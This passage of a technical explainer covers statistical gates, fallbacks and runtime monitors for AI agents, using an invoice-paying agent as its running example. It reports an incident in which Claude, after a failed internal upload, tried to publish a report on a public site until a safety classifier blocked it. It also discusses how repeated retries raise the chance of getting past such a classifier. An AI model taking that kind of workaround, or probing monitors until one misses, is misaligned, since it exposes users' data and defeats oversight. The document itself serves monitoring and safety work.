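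They also need more data. If an operator splits a 1% target equally among three stages, each stage needs at least 299 audited runs, compared with 99 for a single check. Sun and colleagues use a separate set for each stage, which triples the number of audits. Their proof would also allow all stages to share one set.

On MMLU at α = 0.45, the stage figures added up to 40.6% on the questions used for checking, but the risk on the test questions was 16.7%. Chance can hardly explain such a gap between samples of 300 to 400 questions. The test questions were probably easier, in which case the exchangeability that the guarantee requires did not hold. The risk stayed below the target, but it might not have if the test questions had been harder. On the other two benchmarks, the figures agreed closely.

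### A guarantee on average and a guarantee with confidence

The 5% that conformal risk control guarantees is an average over the next run and all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. But the company has only one calibration set, and if it contains unusually few low-scoring failures, the threshold will be too high until the next calibration.

Suppose 100 companies run identical agents, and each calibrates on its own 999 independent runs with a finely adjustable threshold. Their true accepted-failure risks would average 5%, but about 48 companies would have a risk above 5%, and about ten would have one above 5.9%. These figures follow from the binomial distribution and don't depend on the score. The polyp test by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows a similar spread. Its average was just under the 10% target, but the standard deviation between splits was 1.1 percentage points, so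 many individual splits must have exceeded the target. Part of that spread comes from the limited number of test images.

An average is good enough for a vendor that calibrates the layer separately for hundreds of customers and is responsible for their total losses. A hospital with one deployment has more reason to care how likely its own threshold is to be bad.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) address this in *Learn then Test*. The operator chooses a target risk α and an error probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, calibration produces a threshold whose true risk is at most α. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, on average at most ten of the 100 companies would have a true risk above 5%. The guarantee doesn't limit how far above 5% their risk could be.

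In one of the paper's image-recognition experiments, a version of the method exceeded its targets in 10% of the random splits, exactly the share allowed.

### Learn then Test

For each candidate threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe. For λ = 0.2, the hypothesis is that the true risk is above 5%. The operator computes a p-value, which is an upper bound on the probability of a record at least as good as the observed one if the hypothesis were true. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe.

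Testing many thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. With δ = 10% and 20 candidates, a threshold passes only if its p-value is at most 0.5%. Fixed-sequence testing is usually less conservative. The operator fixes the order of the candidates before looking at the calibration data, normally from the most cautious to the least, and tests each at the full 10%. Testing stops at the first failure, and the operator may use any threshold that passed before it.

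Kotte explains why this needs no correction. The procedure can accept a truly unsafe threshold only if it passes the first such threshold in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds even if the risk rises and falls along the sequence, so the method can control the failure rate among accepted runs. However, it requires calibration runs drawn independently from one population, a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

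The invoice company now asks for a failure rate of at most 5% among accepted runs, with 90% confidence. One way to test this uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of independent numbers between 0 and 1. In Kotte's version, the upper limit on the true failure rate is

observed rate + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)),

where m is the number of accepted runs. At λ = 0.2 this is 2.0% + 5.5% = 7.5%, which is above 5%. The other thresholds do worse, so the company can't certify any of them. Even 500 accepted runs without a single failure would not have been enough.

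Hoeffding's inequality is so cautious here because it allows for outcomes as variable as coin flips, while payments that are right 98% of the time vary far less. An exact test takes this lower variability into account. Once λ is fixed, the accepted runs all have the same unknown chance of failure, as *COIN* (2025) sets out for question answering, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. If the true failure rate at λ = 0.2 were 5%, the company would expect 25 failures in 500 runs. The chance of seeing ten or fewer would be about 0.0005, so 0.2 passes easily.

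At λ = 0.4, 28 of the 700 runs failed, an observed rate of 4.0%. A true rate of 5% would give 35 failures on average, and the chance of seeing 28 or fewer would be about 0.13. That is just above the permitted 0.10, so the threshold fails, though it would have passed with 27 failures. The company must therefore use λ = 0.2 and send half of its invoices to the fallback.

The confidence requirement and the change of denominator both contribute to this difference. The next table separates their effects by also testing the accepted-failure risk with 90% confidence. All rows use a 5% limit and the same five thresholds.

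| What the guarantee limits | Kind of guarantee | Highest threshold that passes | Share of runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted-failure risk | On average | 0.6 | 82% |
| Accepted-failure risk | 90% confidence, exact test | 0.4 | 70% |
| Failure rate among accepted runs | 90% confidence, exact test | 0.2 | 50% |
| Failure rate among accepted runs | 90% confidence, Hoeffding | None | 0% |

The coarse list of thresholds exaggerates the differences. With a finely adjustable threshold, requiring 90% confidence on the accepted-failure risk would reduce the number of permitted failures from 49 to 40. With ten times as many audited runs, the reduction would be proportionally smaller, from 499 to 471.

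### What the stricter guarantee costs in practice

The choice of bound also matters with real models. Kotte tried to certify a limit on the average loss among accepted outputs, with 90% confidence, for 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. He certified 51 with Hoeffding's inequality, 72 with empirical Bernstein, which uses the measured variance, and 80 with a sequential betting method. None of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data. Empirical Bernstein would also narrowly certify λ = 0.2 for the invoice company.

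*Learn then Test* uses Hoeffding–Bentkus, a tighter general-purpose bound for losses anywhere between 0 and 1. Kotte found that, pooled over repeated splits, the risk on test data exceeded the target in 6 of 479 cases certified with this bound and 1 of 261 certified with plain Hoeffding. Both rates are far below the permitted 10%, so the more conservative plain Hoeffding bound adds little protection.

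It is less clear how much an operator gains by accepting a limit that holds only on average. *LEC* (2025) presents a method that limits the failure rate among accepted answers on average over calibration sets. With one model and a 5% target, the rate averaged 4.97% over 500 random splits. Methods based on exact binomial confidence limits kept the rate well below the target but accepted fewer answers.

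*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite when it compared Learn then Test with one of its own methods. Learn then Test kept more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons. With one 32-billion-parameter model and a 20% target, it kept 99.9% of answers, of which 16.0% were wrong, while the other method kept 77.5%, of which 7.8% were wrong. A method with a confidence guarantee can therefore accept more answers than another method that is conservative for other reasons. The paper suggests that Learn then Test may be the better choice for a fixed deployment because it certifies the threshold in use.

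A poor score makes either guarantee less efficient. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used Learn then Test to decide when a model could stop reasoning and answer. All the models they compared met their accuracy targets. But a model trained only to give correct answers had less useful confidence scores, so the method chose thresholds that were too cautious, and the model used more computation than it needed. Another model stated its confidence in words and used only a few distinct values, so its accuracy moved in steps as the target changed, because no threshold could separate the many answers that shared a score.

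The operator also has to design the score without using the calibration runs. If engineers adjust the score until it catches the failures in those 999 runs, F(λ) will be too low, and neither guarantee holds. They need other audited runs to design the score, which adds to the cost of calibration.

The invoice company's threshold of λ = 0.4 narrowly failed the exact test on the planned 999 runs. It would pass with 1,250 runs in the same proportions, with 35 failures among 875 accepted runs. But if the company adds 251 runs only because the first test failed, it gives an unsafe threshold a second chance to pass, and the probability of error can exceed 10%. The company would have to fix the larger number in advance, start again with fresh runs, or use an anytime-valid test, which allows repeated looks at the data.

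## After a stop: retry, roll back, abort or ask a person

The calibration guarantee covers only the runs that the gate accepts. A stopped run counts as zero loss, whatever happens next. The invoice company could hand every stopped payment to a clerk who approves them all unread and still keep its accepted-failure risk within the 5% target, even though just as many suppliers as before would receive the wrong amount.

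To count everything that goes wrong, the company has to add the failures that get past the fallback:

total failure = E[AY] + E[(1 − A)Y′].

A is 1 if the gate accepts a run and 0 if the gate stops it. Y is 1 if the agent's own run failed, and Y′ is 1 if the job still fails after the fallback. Conformal risk control bounds P(A = 1, Y = 1), the probability that the gate accepts a failed run, but not P(A = 0, Y′ = 1), the probability that the gate stops a run and the job still fails after the fallback.

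Suppose the fallback repairs a share *c* of the failed runs that reach it and spoils none of the sound ones. Total failure is then R + (1 − c)(μ − R), where R is the accepted-failure risk and μ is the failure rate with no layer. At the threshold of 0.6, the company's gate would have accepted 49 of the 120 failures in its 999 runs and stopped the other 71. Total failure would be 4.9% if the fallback repaired all 71, and 12.0%, the same as with no layer, if it repaired none. To keep the total at 5%, the fallback would have to repair about 99% of the stopped failures.

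A stricter threshold can't make up for a poor fallback. Even a gate that stopped every run would leave a total failure rate of (1 − c)μ. If the fallback repairs one failure in four, the company can't get that rate below 9%.

The fallback can also turn correct payments into failures. Of the 179 payments the gate would have stopped, 108 were correct. If the fallback causes one in ten of those to fail, the total failure rate rises by another 1.1 percentage points.

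### Trying again

The cheapest fallback is to retry. If every attempt were independent and had the same odds as the first, and the company retried until the gate accepted, every invoice would end in an accepted run. The total failure rate would then equal the failure rate among accepted runs, which is 6.0% at this threshold. Real retries will probably do worse, because the stopped invoices are riskier than average and an agent that searches the same archive with the same query is likely to find last year's contract again.

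Stage budgets like those of Sun and colleagues can extend the guarantee to a retry, but someone still has to handle the invoices that the gate stops twice.

An agent's workaround can be more dangerous than the original failure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company. Claude, the model behind the coding agent Claude Code, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A second model, which checks actions before they take effect, blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

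That second model, the classifier in "auto mode", is a gate, although Anthropic does not describe setting its cut-off from a target risk. Anthropic's earlier engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes what happens after a block. The agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is available, the process ends.

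The limit on repeated blocks matters because each retry is another chance to get past the classifier. In a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. If an agent made three equally dangerous attempts, and the classifier missed each with that probability independently, at least one would get through in 43% of cases. This calculation is pessimistic because Anthropic reports that a blocked agent usually finds an alternative path. Allowing retries also makes false alarms less disruptive. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and each such block typically leads to one retry instead of ending the session.

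### Choosing a response with a second model

CORA, the gate for phone-operating agents by Feng and colleagues, selects a response for each action it stops. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, based on the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the action itself. Because the score depends on the action as well as the screen, a tap on "Cancel" and a tap on "Confirm Transfer" in the same window can get different scores.

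Actions above the threshold go to the Diagnostician, a model that can read text and screenshots. It writes a short explanation and classifies the danger as misuse (the user asked for something harmful), injection (text on the screen is meant to redirect the agent) or misbehaviour (the agent has made a mistake). It then recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent reconsider. Both models treat the user's original goal as fixed and everything on the screen as untrusted evidence. Without this rule, the threshold that kept harm within a 5% target fell from 0.952 to 0.378.

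Feng and colleagues tested CORA on their own benchmark of 150 harmful phone tasks. In the table, AutoGLM and UI-TARS-1.5 are phone agents, and the next two rows show AutoGLM with simpler safeguards. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the system chose its response to harmful steps.

| System | Harmful and executed, of all steps | Harmful, of executed steps | Steps executed | Intervention F1 |
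|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM, unguarded | 3.58% | 6.42% | 44.44% | 39.56 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, unguarded | 5.73% | 11.82% | 54.55% | 57.14 |
| AutoGLM with a model as critic | 4.30% | 7.97% | 46.46% | 44.21 |
| AutoGLM with hand-written rules | 24.37% | 22.59% | 47.47% | 55.93 |
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% | 79.80% | 85.29 |

The paper emphasizes the rise in F1 from 44.21 with a model as critic to 85.29. The critic is a weak comparison, because both the hand-written rules and the unguarded UI-TARS-1.5 scored higher. The F1 score also covers only harmful steps and grades each response against a fixed key: abort for misuse, confirm for injection and reconsider for misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues trained the Diagnostician to choose among these responses, while the critic was an off-the-shelf model. A correct choice earns full credit whether or not it would prevent the harm. For example, the correct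 response to a malicious pop-up is to ask the user, who may well approve the harmful step.

CORA did slightly worse than the unguarded AutoGLM on harm, with 4.37% of all steps both harmful and executed, against 3.58%. But CORA also executed far more steps, so a smaller share of its executed steps were harmful. The paper calls the share of steps executed the "goal achievement rate", although it defines this rate by counting steps, not goals.

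Small differences in the table are weak evidence, because some of the numbers contradict the paper's definitions. The harmful share of executed steps can't be smaller than the harmful share of all steps, but the table shows a smaller share for the hand-written rules.

CORA's calibration bounds the figure in the first column but not the second. At the 5% target Feng and colleagues used in their tests of single components, CORA would pass on the first figure but fail on the second.

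In one of those component tests, on 1,075 held-out steps with the threshold at 0.952, the system executed 89.95% of the steps, and 2.42% of all steps were harmful and executed. In a test of the Diagnostician at the same threshold, the figures were 93.30% and 5.67%, and the second is over the target. The paper does not explain the difference. The second test may also count actions that the gate rejected and the Diagnostician then released, which would fit the numbers. In that case, the Diagnostician released about 36 actions, about 35 of them harmful, and the system as a whole would have exceeded the target even though the gate met it. With simple rules in place of the Diagnostician, harmful executed steps reached 8.84%.

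CORA's Diagnostician stepped in on only 0.42% of steps across 150 benign tasks. AutoGLM completed eight of 20 general phone tasks with CORA and six without it, a difference too small to show that CORA helps agents recover from mistakes.

### Finding how far to roll back

A rollback returns the agent to an earlier point in the run and continues from there. That point has to come before the error, but going back further than necessary discards correct work. If the invoice agent took the price from the wrong contract and returns only to the currency conversion, it will convert the same wrong price again.

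In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to choose the restart point. Given a failed run, their method returns an unbroken stretch of steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability, such as 80%. They define the decisive error as the earliest one from which the system can't recover.

A language model first scores each step for how likely it is to be the decisive error. The rollback version of the method then starts at the last step and keeps adding earlier ones as long as the sum of their scores, divided by the number of steps in the run, stays within a limit. Suppose the invoice agent's five steps are reading the invoice, finding the contract, converting the currency, calculating the sum and paying, with scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. From the last step back to the first, the running sums divided by five are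 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.20 and 0.22. With a limit of 0.21, the contract search is the earliest step included, so the agent restarts there with a record of its failed attempt.

The method sets the limit from past failed runs in which someone has marked the decisive step. For each run, it adds up the scores from that step to the end. It then chooses a limit that at least 80% of these totals fall within, with a small correction for the number of runs. By exchangeability, the next failed run's total also falls within the limit with at least 80% probability, and when it does, the stretch reaches back to the decisive error.

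This guarantees the location of the error, but the retry can still fail. In tests on school mathematics problems with planted errors, the system solved 77% of problems after a conformal rollback when the errors came early, 68% when they came in the middle and 75% when they came late. Restarting at the single most likely error step, with no guarantee, gave 76%, 67% and 71%, all within one standard deviation of the conformal results. For middle and late errors, the single-step method also went back far enough more often, in 86% of runs compared with 81% and 82% for the conformal method. The comparison does not include restarting from the beginning, so it is unclear whether choosing a restart point helped at all. When the errors came early, the conformal method redid 90% of the steps anyway.

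Real runs were harder to narrow down. On 184 failed runs from real multi-agent systems, the version used for rollbacks ruled out only 12% of the steps on average. Another version, working from the opposite end of the run, ruled out about 30%, but the stretch it returns always starts at the first step, so rolling back to the start of that stretch restarts the whole run.

The method also assumes that the run has failed and contains one decisive error, whereas a gate stops a run when an error is only suspected. Most of the payments that the invoice company's gate stopped were correct, and the method would still identify some step in those as the decisive error. Rolling back the agent's state also cannot recall an email or a bank transfer.

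### Deferring when models debate

A layer may also hand a case to a person as soon as the evidence is too weak to act on. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for groups of models that debate a multiple-choice question. Three models exchange arguments over four rounds, and each states a probability for every option. The system averages these probabilities and keeps every option above a cut-off, which is calibrated so that the correct answer is kept at least 95% of the time. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remain, the case gets a full review.

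This rule also limits how often the system acts on a wrong answer. The system acts only when one answer remains on the list, so it can be wrong only if the correct answer is missing, which happens at most 5% of the time. But this guarantee assumes the round is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover the system's practice of saving time by stopping the debate at the first round that leaves a single answer.

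Agreement between the models is a poor substitute for such a rule. All three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in 586 of 4,158 test questions. The list in the last round had several options in 81.9% of these cases, so the system would have sent about 480 to a person and acted on most of the other 106. It would also have sent a person about 1,095 (31.9%) of the 3,434 questions on which the models agreed on the right answer. Roughly 30% of the questions sent from these two groups would have contained a real error.

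A plain rule that acts only when the top probability is at least 95% did about as well, flagging 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the correct ones. The conformal version adds the guarantee and the shortlist, but the shortlist helps little on hard questions. In law, the system referred 93.8% of questions, and the shortlist in the last round still held almost seven of the ten options on average.

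A follow-up by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, addresses when to stop a debate. After each round, the system looks up the most similar past debates (at least 128) and uses them to calculate a cautious lower limit on the probability that the current answer is right. It acts once this limit is high enough. If the limit is still too low after the last round, it refers the question to a person. This keeps the chance of acting wrongly within a declared budget, even though the stopping time depends on the debate.

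This method requires stronger assumptions. The operator has to know how much accuracy can vary among similar debates, and how much information is lost by summarizing a whole debate in two numbers. The paper sets the information loss at 2% and offers diagnostics that can show an assumption is wrong but can't confirm that it holds. It reports that the system used only 9–12% of its budget on the benchmarks where it acted. This is weak evidence of safety, because the paper chose budgets for which wrong actions would use no more than about 10% in the training data. Its search also allowed budgets of up to five times the error rate of answering every question.

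### How often people catch a dangerous action

All of these systems end by asking a person, but none of their tests measured what the person then does. Anthropic measured this for Claude Code in a study published in August 2026. The company was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a test environment, where they approved or refused an AI agent's requests to run commands. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's decision.

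The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so people would have added little as a second check on the commands it accepted.

The testers' catch rate also fell during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's catch rate stayed the same.

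In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them, and the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. The two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance, because a plan is easier to judge than an isolated command and people may also reject a plan out of preference. Still, the difference suggests that reviewers' attention depends on what they are asked to review.

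The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss just because of who paid for the study, but the setting probably exaggerates it. Testers had no codebase of their own to protect, and each saw one dangerous command among many safe ones. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

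### What the catch rate does to total failure

For illustration only, the next table applies the two catch rates to the invoice company's stopped payments. It assumes that whoever checks the payments corrects every wrong one they catch and leaves the correct ones unchanged.

| Threshold λ | Stopped runs | Total failure if the fallback catches 13.6% | Total failure if the fallback catches 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
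| 0.2 | 499 | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 299 | 10.8% | 3.8% |
| 0.6 | 179 | 11.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.8 | 79 | 11.5% | 8.4% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 12.0% | 12.0% |

At the calibrated threshold of 0.6, the weaker fallback reduces total failure from 12.0% to 11.0%, and the stronger one reduces it to 5.7%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 adds 320 reviews. This removes more than half of the remaining failures with the stronger fallback, but only about one in twenty with the weaker one.

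More reviews may also tire the reviewers. Suppose they catch 17% of the wrong payments at a threshold of 0.6, but only 5% at 0.2 because the queue is almost three times as long. Total failure then rises from 10.8% to 11.5%, so the company would make more wrong payments even though the stricter gate has a much lower accepted-failure risk.

Neither catch rate applies directly to invoices. An accountant with the current contract at hand should catch far more than 13.6%. The classifier might catch far less than 89% of upstream errors, because Anthropic built it to receive only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Excluding tool outputs protects it from malicious text hidden there but also prevents it from detecting that a search returned last year's contract.

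### Tired reviewers and lost skills

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to do it. In the short run, people face more steps than they can follow and start approving out of habit. Over time, they stop doing the underlying work and lose the skill to judge it. This extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it does more by itself.

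They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as evidence that the agent did well, and use it in training. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next review even harder. An accept-or-intervene layer has the same problem if the company uses reviewers' approvals as audited labels, because every wrong payment a reviewer approves would enter the calibration set as a success and push the threshold up.

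The evidence is stronger for fatigue than for lasting skill loss. The decline within Anthropic's sessions fits the claim about fatigue, but a study of single sessions can't show whether people lose skills over months. For evidence of skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, studies of people writing and reasoning with chatbots, and developers' own accounts. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they answer that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out.

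A selective gate would partly address this concern. It would send the invoice company's reviewers 179 payments instead of 999, and two in five would be wrong instead of about one in eight. Reviewers who regularly find errors have a reason to keep looking. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend saving scarce expert attention for decisions that need judgement. The Claude Code study doesn't test whether such a gate would help, because its participants met a single planted danger in a stream of routine requests.

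But a gate that removes the easy cases also gives reviewers less practice. An accountant who sees only suspicious payments may gradually forget what a normal one looks like, and the remaining cases demand the most skill. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to regularly do some of the work without AI. They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's.

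Another of their proposals would estimate the reviewers' catch rate, the number missing from the total-failure formula. The company can plant known errors among the stopped payments and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 60 of 100, the catch rate is about 60%, give or take ten percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones, since reviewers who catch a misplaced decimal point may still miss an outdated contract. Mitchell and colleagues propose a break or retraining for reviewers who miss errors, but they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to measure performance.

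### The legal duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the requirement, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, override or reverse them, and intervene. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

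As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The law firm Garrigues says the duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems built into regulated products. An agent that only pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

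Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so a selective gate could comply with it. It also sets no minimum catch rate. But a gate that shows people only the stopped runs would probably not be enough by itself, because overseers must also be able to notice and interrupt failures in runs the gate has accepted.

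## How the layer relates to runtime monitoring

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it operates. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes it from auditing a model before deployment and from investigating incidents afterwards. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), good monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and strategies that nobody sanctioned.

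An accept-or-intervene gate is a runtime monitor that can stop a run. Other monitors use fixed rules, learned classifiers or statistical alarms. A fixed rule compares an action with a written condition, so the invoice company could block any payment based on an expired contract. A learned classifier is a model that estimates how likely a run is to be wrong or harmful. A statistical alarm tracks the results of many runs and goes off when failures become too frequent. Rules and classifiers can stop a payment before it goes out, but a statistical alarm needs the audited results of past payments, so it can only stop later ones.

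### Fixed rules

Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested rules at handoffs, the points where one agent passes its work to the next. Before each handoff, software compares the message with a record of what the workflow permits, such as price limits and required fields. The check uses no language model, so the same message and settings always give the same verdict. In a demonstration, a pricing agent applied a 40% discount where the contract allowed 10%. The arithmetic was correct, and only the comparison with the contract revealed the error.

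Elina ran 522 trials of six simulated workflows, planting errors in the data. The first version of the paper reported better results in all six. A later audit found that the scoring had sometimes counted false alarms as caught errors, so Elina reviewed all 94 stops by hand. The checks had caught the planted error in 45 cases and a genuine, unplanted error in 13. One stop was a justified escalation, and the other 35 (37%) were false alarms caused by defects in the checking system. In eight of these, the software treated a legitimately empty field, such as a patient's list of allergies, as missing information.

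Elina excluded trials with stops that the scoring could not trace to a real defect and found that the checks raised scores by 7.7% to 29.1% in five workflows and by 0.8% in software development. When it counted those stops as failed work instead, the checks lowered scores in four of the six workflows. An operator whose staff quickly release wrongly stopped work would probably see a result in between.

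Elina gives no overall miss rate. A false statement can pass whenever it breaks no written rule, and a rule can detect an error without stopping it. One agent repeatedly double-counted revenue, and the software only logged a warning because nobody had set that rule to block.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on misses. The system it describes allows an action only if the action satisfies every condition on the user's role, the tool, the data, the budget and any required approval. An agent that takes over a task inherits the limits of the agent that delegated it. The paper compares this system with a simpler one that checks only roles and a list of allowed tools.

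| Measure | Roles and allowed tools | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped or restricted | 565 of 842 (67.1%) | 798 of 842 (94.8%) |
| Safe actions stopped or restricted | 23 of 1,094 (2.1%) | 46 of 1,094 (4.2%) |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |

In 121 of the 798 interventions, the system asked a person for approval, so the outcome depended on that person. It handled the other 677 by itself, which is 80% of all unsafe actions.

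The system caught all 104 attempts to escape limits through delegation and all 58 cases of an exhausted budget, two categories where it had the facts it needed. Tripathi and colleagues trace the 44 misses mainly to ambiguous intent and to wrong or missing metadata, such as mislabelled documents and incomplete tool descriptions. The system did worst on attempts to break out of a restricted environment or reach the network, missing nine of 43.

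The invoice company's rule against expired contracts would have the same weakness. If someone filed last year's contract under this year's date, every payment based on it would pass. The 94.8% measures only how well the system applied its own policy. Tripathi and colleagues define an unsafe action as one that breaks at least one of the policy's conditions, so an error that no condition covers would count as safe.

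### Learned classifiers

A learned classifier can catch errors that nobody thought to write a rule for, but its misses are harder to predict. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) measures how these misses vary with the kind of error. The main monitor was trained only on successful runs and flags runs that look unusual, using signals such as the text of each step, the tools called and the time taken. The table shows this monitor's catch rates for planted faults in up to nine collections of real agent runs.

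| Planted fault | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Malformed data | 5–50% |
| Wrong document | 0–20% |

Wrong-document errors, the kind the invoice company faces, were the hardest to catch, probably because the run otherwise looks normal. Adding signals about the content of tool results raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59% overall, but did not improve detection when the corruption left the text of the results unchanged.

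A language model acting as judge missed different kinds of failure from the cheaper monitor. It caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of sound runs. It caught every agent that drifted from its goal but only 18% of the runs with corrupted context, while the cheaper monitor caught every run with corrupted context. Using both would therefore cover more kinds of failure than either alone.

Dubey also tested a fixed check that recalculates a run's stated total from the tool results the agent received. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 sound runs, while the learned monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of the sound runs. But the fixed check would accept a total based on last year's contract, because the total would still match the tool results. Dubey notes that catching a plausible but wrong value requires an outside reference.

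Dubey also tested returning flagged runs to the last step that gathered facts and continuing from there. This recovered 45% of failures, while a control that only resampled recovered 16%.

An operator can estimate how many failures a classifier misses by testing it on known ones. AISI did this with a monitor for cheating by models, using examples that people had identified. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, because it may miss other cases.

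### From a signal to a threshold

A monitor produces a signal, and calibration sets a threshold on that signal with a stated risk. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) had one model score a text for safety as another wrote it. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold, which they set with conformal risk control or with a stricter high-confidence bound.

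Their main experiments limit the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that the monitor flags. The method can instead limit the miss rate, the share of bad outputs that the monitor fails to flag. Both differ from the accepted-failure risk, which is the miss rate multiplied by the base failure rate. At a threshold of 0.6, the invoice company's gate would have missed 49 of 120 failures, a miss rate of 41%, and stopped 108 of 879 sound payments, a false-alarm rate of 12%. Its accepted-failure risk would have been about 5%, so the gate can meet a 5% target even with a 41% miss rate.

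Calibration can't make a weak signal informative. Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors on mathematics problems, allowing about 30% false alarms. A monitor using a model trained to check each step caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while one using the word probabilities of the model that wrote the solution caught only about half.

An operator can also calibrate a fixed rule by scoring an action 1 if it violates the rule and 0 otherwise. There is then no intermediate threshold to choose, so calibration can only show whether the rule meets the target. If the 1,936 actions tested by Tripathi and colleagues were a random sample of an operator's traffic, the 44 misses would give (1 + 44)/1,937, or 2.3%, which meets a 5% target. But they built the workload for testing, so the result is weak evidence about any operator's real traffic.

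Dubey concludes that the learned monitor's ranking of runs carried over to new agents but its threshold did not. On another project's runs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.745. At the 5% false-alarm setting, however, it caught only 4.8% of failures, partly because most of these runs ended within three steps of the first error.

### An alarm over many runs

The invoice company also needs to notice if accepted failures become more common after calibration. It could run an ordinary significance test on recent audits every week, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that, on evaluation results in which nothing had changed, such a rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another, while an anytime-valid alarm did so in 3%.

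An anytime-valid alarm keeps a running value M, which starts at 1. After each audited run, the company multiplies M by

1 + η(R − α).

R is 1 if the gate accepted the run and it failed, and 0 otherwise. The target is α, and η is the size of a bet (in the section on thresholds, η was the cost of a stop). M can't become negative as long as η is between 0 and 1/α. The alarm goes off when M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest false-alarm probability the company will accept.

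M behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that the accepted-failure risk is above the target α. If the risk never exceeds α, whatever happened in earlier runs, then R − α is zero or negative on average and no bet favours the gambler. The probability that M ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, by *Ville's inequality*.

To see why, take δ = 0.05 and suppose that many gamblers each start with €1 and stop if they reach €20. Their average wealth can't rise above €1, because no bet is favourable. If more than 5% of them reached €20, those gamblers alone would bring the average above €1. The argument works for any number of bets, so the company can check M after every audit for as long as it likes.

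Opoku and Banahene use this kind of alarm, with an exponential factor and a correction term that keeps the factor's average at or below 1. The simpler factor above needs no correction. Some methods for updating the threshold use the same mathematics, but the alarm does not change the threshold.

With α = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and η = 1, each accepted failure multiplies M by 1.95 and every other audited run multiplies it by 0.95. The alarm goes off at 20, which takes at least five failures. If a share p of runs are accepted failures, the logarithm of M changes by an average of

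p ln 1.95 + (1 − p) ln 0.95

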